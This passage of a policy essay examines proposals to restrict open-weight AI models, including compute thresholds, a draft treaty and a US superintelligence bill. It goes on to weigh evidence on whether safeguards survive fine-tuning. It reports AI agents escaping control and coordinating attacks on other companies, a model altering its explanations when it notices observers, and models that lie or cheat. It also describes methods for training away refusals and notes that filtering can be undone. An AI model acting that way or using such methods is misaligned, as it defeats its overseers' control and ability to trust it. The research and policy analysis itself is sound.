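The last limit would still allow ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 240 billion tokens, by the rule of thumb for training compute. A company would need inspectors only once it passed 24 billion tokens, and few companies own that much text. The limit would stop anyone from turning an old open-weight model into a much stronger one through heavy further training, as DeepSeek did when it built its reasoning model R1 from the earlier V3. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. If those rounded figures are roughly right, the additional training for R1 would also have exceeded the limit on post-training.

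Limits on training compute need a way to catch cheats, and the draft relies on chips for this. Within 120 days, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility, although they would keep ownership and could go on using the chips remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement likens them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The cap follows from the training limits. Sixteen such chips, used efficiently, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so:

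10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with unregistered hardware could within a week reach the level that needs approval, but would need two years to reach the forbidden level. Inspectors would check that the chips inside the declared facilities were running existing models and not training new ones. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

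The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would let people train dangerous models with less compute. The restrictions cover research on more capable or more efficient methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across computers in different places, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

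The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same limits on training and chips. It gives power to a council of fifteen countries, while the November draft starts with two. It also allows a medium-sized run to go ahead if the international agency doesn't reply within 30 days, though the agency can ask for more time. The November draft requires explicit consent.

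### What the draft leaves open to publishers

No clause in the agreement forbids people to publish model weights. The closest is Article VIII, which bars countries from sharing prohibited research, including by hosting or publishing it. This would cover a paper describing a forbidden training method, and perhaps code that implements one, but would not obviously cover the weights of a legally trained model.

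Appendix B, which lists steps governments could take before any treaty, mentions open models twice. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open model weights relating to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that a federal agency assess how open-source models affect national security. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, covers all fifteen articles but does not mention open weights.

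This scheme would make a separate release ban largely unnecessary. Scher and colleagues consider models trained within the limits safe enough for anyone to have, and there would be no models above the limits to release because training them would be illegal. The ban on research would also stop legal models from improving much, so open-weight developers could keep releasing new models, but only ones near or below the standard of 2025.

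People could also keep the models they have. According to the commentary on Article IV, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot feasibly prevent people from using those, so they propose preventing only large modifications.

The cap on chips would still change who can run the biggest models privately. The draft counts memory as well as speed, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed, so a business holding the whole model in its own chips' memory would exceed the cap and have to put its cluster in a monitored facility. A business running Ergo at half a byte per parameter would need only about 550 gigabytes and could stay under the cap.

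Under this design, a company that had trained a powerful closed model before the agreement took effect could apparently publish its weights afterwards. A government could try to stop it under Article I, which contains a general promise not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but publishing an old model may not qualify. Drafters worried about misuse would probably have closed this gap, which suggests that they were giving little thought to open weights.

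The second gap grows with time. The draft leaves existing models alone because, as of August 2025, running them did not seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. If the weights of such a model were already public, leaving old models alone would no longer make sense, and a ban on use would be hard to avoid.

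### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a US bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. In the most serious case, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had found one another and coordinated an attack. Large companies were running all of these systems when they escaped, and none of the cases depended on a model that a stranger had downloaded.

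The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI below that level. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and the pause.

The definition of superintelligence has varied. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as any system that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the bill as introduced refers to AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity.

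The choice between "match" and "surpass" could affect products already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term usually reserved for AI at about the human level. A court could find Astra illegal under the summary's wording, but would need evidence of a more capable system under the wording that The Standard reports.

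The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold the EU uses for systemic risk. The head of the new department would adjust the bill's threshold every year. Until the department had staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not already been released. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

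A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard reports that others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property and lose permission to operate, which the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

Press accounts of the bill do not mention a separate rule for open weights, but several provisions would affect them:

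- The ban on superintelligence covers acquiring and distributing it as well as building it. If someone published the weights of such a system, the publisher would be breaking the law and so would everyone who downloaded them.
- The words "can easily be modified", if they survive, would count against a developer that publishes, since it would have to answer for whatever an outsider could easily turn the model into.
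- The pause would forbid people to fine-tune an open-weight model above the threshold, however small the job. A hospital that wanted to adapt such a model to its own records would have to wait for the new department. It could apparently go on using the unaltered version.
- After the pause, publishing the weights of an advanced model would be a form of distribution and would need a licence. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a dangerous system modified, taken offline or made inoperative. A developer could not carry out that order on copies it did not hold, and a cautious regulator might refuse a licence for that reason alone.

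While it was in force, the American bill would be stricter on fine-tuning than MIRI's treaty, because its limit depends on the size of the original model rather than the size of the new training run. The start-up that adapts a Chinese model on its own servers could continue under the treaty, but under the bill it would have to stop fine-tuning if the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill's criminal penalties would also apply to people outside the large companies. Tom's Guide lists "unaffiliated individuals" among those who could go to prison for reckless violations.

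Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both remain in committee. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the proposal unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The Trump administration's executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release, which is the core of the bill. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders intends to reintroduce the proposal when the new Congress meets, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who introduced the House bill with Casar, wants her party to make it a priority from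 the new Congress's first day.

### Four models against the thresholds

To show how differently these proposals would work, the table applies only their compute thresholds to four well-known open-weight models, as if each rule had been in force worldwide before the models existed. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb comes to 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are the estimates that Scher and colleagues use.

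| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Center for AI Safety and The Future Society (10²³) | Center for AI Policy (3 × 10²⁴) | SB 1047 (10²⁶) | MIRI draft (10²⁴) | Sanders–Casar pause (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | No open release | Below the limit | Below the limit | Training needs approval | Below the limit |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No open release | No open release | Below the limit | No training | Below the limit |
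| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | No open release | No open release | Below the limit | No training | Below the limit |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 5 × 10²⁴ | No open release | No open release | Below the limit | No training | Below the limit |

The Center for AI Policy's rule would have allowed OpenAI to train gpt-oss-120b and sell access to it, but the MIRI draft would have prohibited training the model. For existing models, the MIRI column covers only what would happen if someone tried to train them again, and anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 could keep running it.

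The effect of the release bans depends on whether they apply worldwide. An American rule could have stopped the release of Llama 2 and gpt-oss-120b, but not the models from Abu Dhabi and Hangzhou, which are outside American jurisdiction. MIRI's treaty is the only one of these proposals designed to bind developers in other countries.

Neither piece of legislation covers any of the four models. The Sanders–Casar bill could still harm open weights, because these four models are old. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, and developers have trained larger ones since. An open-weight model of Ergo's design could also pass that threshold with enough training data. The bill would exclude the open models of 2023 to 2025 and apply mainly to the largest ones of today.

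### Where the safety groups stand in 2026

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who fears superintelligence, responded to suspicions that people like him were behind the talk of a ban. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that had made open weights the centre of its activism. He said a few had proposed policies that would end open-weight AI, but that they all treated this as collateral damage. Alexander was defending his own side, so his account needs checking against what the groups have proposed.

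MIRI fits his description well. It wants a more restrictive regime than any other major group does, but its proposed treaty has no release ban, and its commentary on existing open models is about what governments can feasibly enforce. It doesn't present the end of open frontier models as a benefit.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, also directs its main demands at development. In an open letter of March 2023, it asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it organised a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Neither demand is specific to open-weight models. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, likewise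 asks lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence.

The demands of the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI support Alexander's claim that open weights are not the groups' main target, but they don't show that either group would oppose a release ban if Congress took one up. Their silence on open weights is weaker evidence of neutrality than it appears, because a group that wants nobody to build a superintelligent model has no need to say who may publish one. The silence could reflect indifference, sympathy for open developers, or a decision not to provoke them.

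Alexander's "collateral damage" description fits PauseAI least well. PauseAI accused Meta of reckless irresponsibility for releasing Llama 2, an objection specifically to publishing the model. Requiring approval for everything above a billion parameters would also have covered nearly every open-weight language model that people find useful. These positions from 2023 don't settle what the movement wants now, but they show that not everyone in the safety movement saw restrictions on open weights as collateral damage. The Center for AI Policy said openly that it would forbid open release above its threshold, and Ladish asked for government action against a single named model. Alexander's description is fair for MIRI in 2026 but misleading as a history of the movement.

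His neutrality is also limited. He doubts that open-weight AI will be sustainable in the long term, and he expects governments to ban it after the first serious crime committed with it. He would rather wait for that to happen than use the movement's political capital on a fight it would lose, and he thinks open weights have enough benefits that their defenders should get a chance to prove him wrong. An organisation that reasons this way could stay quiet for years and then support a ban within a week of an attack.

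### Intended bans and side effects

A ban on releasing model weights is intended when the rule's supporters would consider it a failure if developers kept publishing them. The Center for AI Policy's threshold was an intended ban by this standard. The restriction is a side effect when the rule could achieve everything its supporters wanted while developers kept publishing, or when it stops publication only by first stopping something else. MIRI's treaty restricts release only as a side effect, because it would achieve its purpose even if developers published every model they were still allowed to train.

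Whether a rule blocks open-weight models intentionally or as a side effect may not matter to someone who loses access to a future model. It matters more to a legislator, who can remove some side effects. Wiener's main purpose in SB 1047 was to make developers of very large models take precautions, so he could limit the bill's shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control without giving up that purpose. An intended ban can't be softened in this way, because exempting open weights would defeat it.

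Other side effects cannot be removed without defeating the rule's purpose. If MIRI exempted open-weight developers from its limit on training, anyone could build a superintelligent system by promising to publish it. Defenders of open weights therefore have to argue against stopping training at all, rather than for an exemption, and many closed developers agree with them on that.

The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on distributing superintelligence follows from the bill's purpose, but its pause on fine-tuning mostly does not. Adapting an existing model to hospital records, for example, brings nobody closer to superintelligence. Congress could allow such work by measuring the compute used for fine-tuning, as MIRI's draft does, instead of the compute used to train the original model.

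## Whether safeguards can survive release

A pause on fine-tuning, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, makes sense if small changes could make a published model much more dangerous. Both main arguments for a ban similarly assume that anyone with a model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards. This has proved true of most safeguards in use. It is less true when a model never learned the dangerous material, though that exception may not last as models improve.

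### What the premise claims

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate modification of its weights. Safeguards don't have to withstand unlimited effort, because someone who can afford to train an equally capable model from scratch doesn't need the published one. The premise is therefore that a person with the weights can remove the safeguards for far less than it would cost to build such a model without them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the defenders' goal as making the cost of removal closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning.

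Publication affects the three main kinds of safeguard differently.

| Safeguard | How it works | What happens on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests that it could otherwise answer | It goes out with the weights, and the holder can train it away |
| Missing knowledge | The developer keeps dangerous material out of the model, usually by leaving it out of the training data | It goes out with the weights, and the holder has to supply what is missing |
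| Monitoring by the host | The host screens requests and answers and cuts off users who abuse the service | It stays on the host's servers and covers no other copy |

Nobody disputes the last row, so the argument is about the first two. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can jailbreak closed models too, even heavily protected ones, by finding prompts that get past the safeguards. But the host of a closed model can repair the weakness once it notices.

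*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US NTIA have both acknowledged that restricting release is one of the strongest safeguards available for frontier models. It adds that neither country has a clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but could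 not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

They first retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

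The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found in its own tests that the altered model was about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points ahead of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused a cybersecurity test, so refusals had not affected its results there. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

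OpenAI therefore released gpt-oss because it considered the model tolerable even without its refusals. The study is good evidence that refusal training does not survive a capable attacker, but weaker evidence about the danger of open-weight models. OpenAI was testing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and that most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what those models could do in the worst case.

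The result is also less reassuring now. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and warned that a series of releases could get there without an obvious jump in any one of them. The hacking abilities later reported for Zhipu's newest open-weight model suggest that the warning was justified.

Some developers release models with weak safeguards, which leaves an attacker little to remove. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American agencies tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

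Refusals may still be worth having if they put off people who won't bother to remove them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this into a mathematical model of release decisions:

casual misuse with safeguards = (1 − δ) × casual misuse without them

Here δ is the share of casual misuse that the safeguards deter. Sophisticated attackers get the model's full abilities with or without them. But δ is an assumption, and it probably shrinks with time, because only one person has to remove the refusals and post the result. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

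### Why refusals come off so easily

A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge it withholds. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research describing fine-tuning as typically adding a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Removing the wrapper takes little training because the model has nothing new to learn.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Some methods train the model to resist later changes, while others, known as unlearning, try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, reports that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it,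 and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. It also mentions research into safeguards with mathematical guarantees, but nobody has yet demonstrated these on a frontier-scale model.

Claims of progress are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and its own measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and offers a common set of tests, with results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Passing even a common test shows only that the attacks in it failed, and a better attack may succeed after release.

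### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested how much harder this makes an attack. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

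The filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list, and documents with two or more went to a small language model, which checked whether the content was a concern. More than 90 per cent of documents were cleared at the first stage, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of those in the main training phase.

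The team then tested the models on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The standard version of this test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

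Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. They resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

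The retraining used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips. That is very little compared with training a new model, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands. The experiment shows that fully restoring the knowledge takes more retraining than this, but not how much more. The researchers think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the harmless test materials alone cost over $200,000 to make and dangerous ones would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of such data an attacker would need.

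Stephen Casper, one of the lead authors, overstated the results when he said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His co-author Kyle O'Brien (2026) has since written that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture", and that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

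OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable closed model whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A model can learn a great deal from the remaining half, so this result is only weak evidence against filtering that removes nearly all the material on a subject.

### Training the dangerous parts separately

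Vaccine researchers may need the same virology that helps a bioweapon maker, so a developer that filters it out of the training data has to train a second, unfiltered model if it wants to sell to them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both models from a single training run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

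The method adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always changes, while the shared part of the network changes only some of the time, so much of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can later switch the module off, or delete it before publishing the rest of the model.

To measure how much ability remains, Roland and colleagues compare the result with an ordinary model trained on everything:

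compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to perform equally well ÷ its full training

"Performing equally well" here means predicting text on the subject with the same accuracy. A ratio of 1 means the ability is intact, while 0.6 means the model does as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training. The ratio is seldom near zero, because general knowledge of English helps a model predict the text of a virology paper.

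Researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed about as much ability as filtering the training data, and the model kept its other abilities. Producing five versions with different permitted subjects took a fifth of the computing power that filtering needed. The method also did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels, which matters because no developer can label the whole internet correctly. In that test, the compute ratio on forbidden subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering.

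The evidence on tampering is much thinner. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted abilities with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what the *Deep Ignorance* team used. They call this a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover some of the ability. Larger models resisted better, up to the largest they trained, which had 5 billion parameters. But they used the same small attack on every model, so it was a smaller fraction of the original training for larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 500 times as many parameters as their largest model. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later stages of training that turn a raw network into a usable assistant.

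Roland and colleagues suggest using the method for open-weight releases but do not test a release. A developer that released a model this way would have to guard the deleted modules, because switching one back on restored the ability to its normal level. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic called this research promising and said that testing should settle whether developers can reduce the risk of a release. For now, the method mainly makes filtering cheaper and has most of filtering's weaknesses.

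### Where missing knowledge fails

Someone using a model can supply information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, as intended, but no combination of defences held when the team both retrained the models and supplied the abstracts.

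In 2025 they thought this weakness was limited, because someone who can find the right document can read it without a model's help. O'Brien now considers that argument a product of the chatbot era. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he knows how to program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An agent can likewise plan the work and correct mistakes for someone who already has the relevant papers.

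A capable model might also work out what it was never taught. A commenter on O'Brien's announcement of the study argued that a model with good general chemistry could reconstruct forbidden knowledge from first principles, and that developers could prevent this only by crippling its general reasoning. He or she granted that 2025 models were poor at this. The objection gets stronger as models improve, and it would be strongest against a superintelligent one.

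Filtering works worst when the dangerous ability consists mostly of useful ones. Facts about enhancing a virus appear in relatively few documents and most users never need them, but hacking relies on the same understanding of software that programmers use to fix bugs. Moonshot had this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks it used in later training, but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

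Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing this comparison, since few developers of large open-weight models have published one like it. But the filtered model beat its predecessor, so the gains from better general training outweighed the losses from filtering. No outsider has verified the scores. They also apply only to the model as released, and someone who buys computing time could train it on the missing material. Moonshot said its aim was to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest goal than making the model safe.

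### Goals are harder to filter than facts

Fears of losing control of AI are mainly about the goals a system pursues, but filtering changes what it knows. Other researchers have removed toxic and other harmful text from training data to try to make models behave better. Some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found that these models did not consistently resist retraining any better. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, a developer can't make a model's goals safe by filtering, because bad goals don't come from a small set of documents that can be removed.

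Developers would then have to train good goals into a model, much as they train in refusals, and someone with the weights could probably train those goals away. This is an inference from the work on refusals, since none of these studies tested a model's goals. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement, the risk in OpenAI's framework closest to loss of control, because gpt-oss was far below the High level for it. The inference is still worrying because the change might happen by accident. If training on Wikipedia can disable circuit breaking, a company that adapts a model to its customer records could weaken other safeguards without noticing.

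Filtering could also help indirectly, by depriving a badly behaved system of the means to escape. One commenter on O'Brien's page proposed removing everything about programming and hacking, but admitted that a superintelligent system would escape anyway and that much of these models' commercial value comes from coding. O'Brien is more interested in removing only offensive hacking knowledge, since many schemes for containing an AI system depend on computer security. He is also studying how much training text describes the tests and controls that researchers use on AI systems, so that it can be left out. Such filtering might delay escape by a system somewhat below superintelligence, but Moonshot's results suggest that it would be difficult to do without losing useful skills.

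Tamper resistance matters to the loss-of-control argument mainly if developers can make a superintelligent model safe. Those who think developers cannot, such as MIRI, have little reason to care whether safeguards would survive publication. Publication is more worrying for people who expect developers to succeed, because anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards.

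## The loss-of-control argument and the lag behind closed models

Removable safeguards matter only if the model underneath is dangerous and nobody can contain the copies. The loss-of-control argument for a ban makes both of those claims. In full, it runs:

1. Someone may build a model that could cause a catastrophe before anyone knows how to align it, that is, how to give it goals that reliably match human interests.
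2. Open-weight models will reach the same level.
3. Once the weights of such a model are public, nobody can monitor or stop every copy.
4. Defences, including better AI systems, will not contain the copies that go wrong.
5. Governments must therefore forbid publication before such a model exists.

MIRI accepts the first premise and concludes that nobody should train such a model. The argument for a release ban also depends on the other premises, because a release ban would still let closed developers build the model without releasing it.

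### Whether alignment will come in time

A model's goals emerge from training, and nobody can read them off the weights or edit them by hand. Scher and colleagues infer that developers are not on track to align a superintelligent system before they build one, and point out that developers have not solved easier problems. Users can still persuade leading models to break their rules, and some models lie to users or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

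Estimates of the danger are informed guesses. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The same article reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that people may lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

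Amodei is more hopeful. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he believes developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Some measurements support him. In one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* also reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model changed its explanations when it recognised that researchers were watching. The lower rate is weaker evidence of safety if Astra also behaves differently when observed.

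Premise 1 claims only that a dangerous model may arrive before alignment does, and nothing in this evidence rules that out.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding the first closed model to reach that score. If the closed model came out in March and the open one in July, the lag is four months, though a different test may give a different lag.

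Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute tests models only on cyber tasks, and Commey reports its latest results. Tom's Hardware gives a figure from Mozilla's September 2026 report. Amodei gave a looser estimate in a 30 November essay, summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compared American laboratories with Chinese ones, which is slightly different from comparing closed models with open ones because some Chinese models are closed.

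| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | Open and closed models on a combined index | About three months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | The same | About four months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading American closed models and open-weight competitors | Just over four months |
| UK AI Security Institute, January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks only | Six to ten months |
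| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | Four to seven months |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Leading open and closed models generally | Under a year |
| Scott Alexander, August 2026 | His own estimate for the best models | About six months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | American laboratories and Chinese models | Rarely more than six to twelve months |

Hedlin describes the gap as closing, as do Özcan and colleagues, and the institute's figures support them. Epoch's figures show the gap growing, but only from three months to four. Alexander thinks the lag has stayed at around six months for several years. The institute's comparison over time is less reliable than it looks, because its 2025 range comes from internal tests and it has not published the results for each model.

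A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. In the joint British and American test, for example, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program, while the best closed models often did. Premise 2 is about whether a model could escape its operators or resist correction, which no estimate in the table measures.

The measured lags also leave out models that companies have not released. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its real lead is three months longer than the public figures suggest. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues in the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the laboratories' internal systems are far ahead and that this gap is probably widening. The difference between public and internal models may have grown in November, when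 Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models. While the pause lasts, open-weight developers can catch up with the models Anthropic sells and still be behind its internal ones.

Premise 2 is plausible on any of these estimates. An open-weight model would match a dangerous closed one within about a year if developers kept publishing weights and the lag did not grow. Developers might stop, as Alibaba did when it kept Qwen4-Max closed. The lag might also grow sharply if closed laboratories used AI to speed up their own research and open-weight developers could not afford to do the same.

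### Running a model and improving it

Followers might fail to keep up because improving a model takes much more computation than running it. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, while training on a token takes about six. Training on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as generating 90 trillion, which would keep a small company's servers busy for a very long time.

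Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Suppose a company owns exactly that many, and each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training a new model with 10²⁵ FLOP would take it:

10²⁵ ÷ (64 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

It would need roughly 1,300 such chips to finish in three months, and the largest models take more computation. Developers also need computation for the many experiments they have to run before they know what to train.

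Alexander says this difference is why he worries less about open models than he once did. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly. People then expected powerful AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, he writes in Astral Codex Ten, so anyone with a copy could have become a frontier laboratory. Today most people with a copy can use the model but cannot build a better one. danielms applies the point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Current open-weight models, danielms argues, are not intelligent enough for this and cannot work on their own for long enough, and developers outside the frontier laboratories lack the compute.

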